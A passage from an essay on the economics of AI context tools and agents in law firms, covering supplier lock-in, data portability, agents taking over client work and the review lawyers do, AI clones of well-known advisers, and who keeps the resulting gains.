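Goldfarb expects competition between AI models to limit suppliers' power. Competition should work well when a firm is choosing its first system, and it will keep working if the firm stores its files in a form any model can read. It works much less well once the context exists only in one supplier's format, because a cheaper or better rival would have to start without that context. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list rules on data portability and interoperability among the things that could spread control more widely. For a law firm, being able to export its files probably matters more than the number of models on sale.

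Suppliers may also pass data on. Fortune's *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (2026) reports that researchers recorded 121 instances of nine staff-monitoring products sending workers' data to outside companies, including Meta. None of the nine was a context tool, and the article doesn't show that anyone learned a client's secrets. But a worker who agreed to let her employer monitor her would not necessarily have known who else received the data.

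A supplier that learned from many firms' files could also sell the best lawyers' methods to everyone else. Confidentiality rules and contracts should prevent this for client files. Where they don't, the firm, like the lawyer who filled in the file, would have given away knowledge that made it hard to replace.

### Agents that make the handoff unnecessary

An AI agent could also do part of the client work itself, with no handoff between people. It would have the whole file and be available at any hour, so a client who wrote at 11 p.m. would get a reply. In Goldin's terms, the tasks the agent can do would have no handoff costs, and for those tasks it would no longer matter whether the lawyer works 40 hours or 60.

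The lawyer would no longer have to answer late calls, but she would also lose the pay for answering them. If she had never much minded the calls, she would be worse off.

Companies are planning for this division of labour. According to Platformer, Meta's chief technology officer described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe an early attempt in 2025, when Anthropic let a model run a small online shop, which failed to make a profit. Models have improved a great deal since then but still fall short of Epoch AI's standard for its own staff, so a professional will have to check much of the work. In fields such as law and medicine, licensing rules may require these checks.

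Lawyers can share the work of checking more easily than the work of advising clients. If the AI agent has the context and the client is used to dealing with it, any qualified lawyer in the firm can review what it produces, much as any pharmacist can check a prescription. This would suit part-time work very well, but it would also leave the reviewing lawyers with little bargaining power unless a client insists on one particular person's judgement.

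Some AI agents may use a star's name without needing the star. Global Neighbours' *When employees leave, their AI clones carry on working* describes a project that appeared in April, after the death of Zhang Xuefeng, a well-known Chinese adviser on college admissions. It aimed to turn his books and interviews into an AI adviser in his style. If clients accept such substitutes, a living star with many published opinions is easier to replace than the $900 in the bargaining example suggests. Stars whose clients pay for private judgement leave less material for others to imitate.

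The firm does not necessarily keep the premium. If every law firm can rent nearly the same agent, none can charge extra for it, and competition should pass most of the gain to clients through lower fees. A firm keeps more if its agent holds a client history that rivals don't have. The agent's supplier gets more if no other supplier's agent is good enough.

The client could also run the agent. A manufacturer whose own system records every contract, dispute and conversation with its lawyers could brief a new firm in an afternoon. Because the client could leave both the lawyer and her employer, it would no longer matter much which of them held the context.
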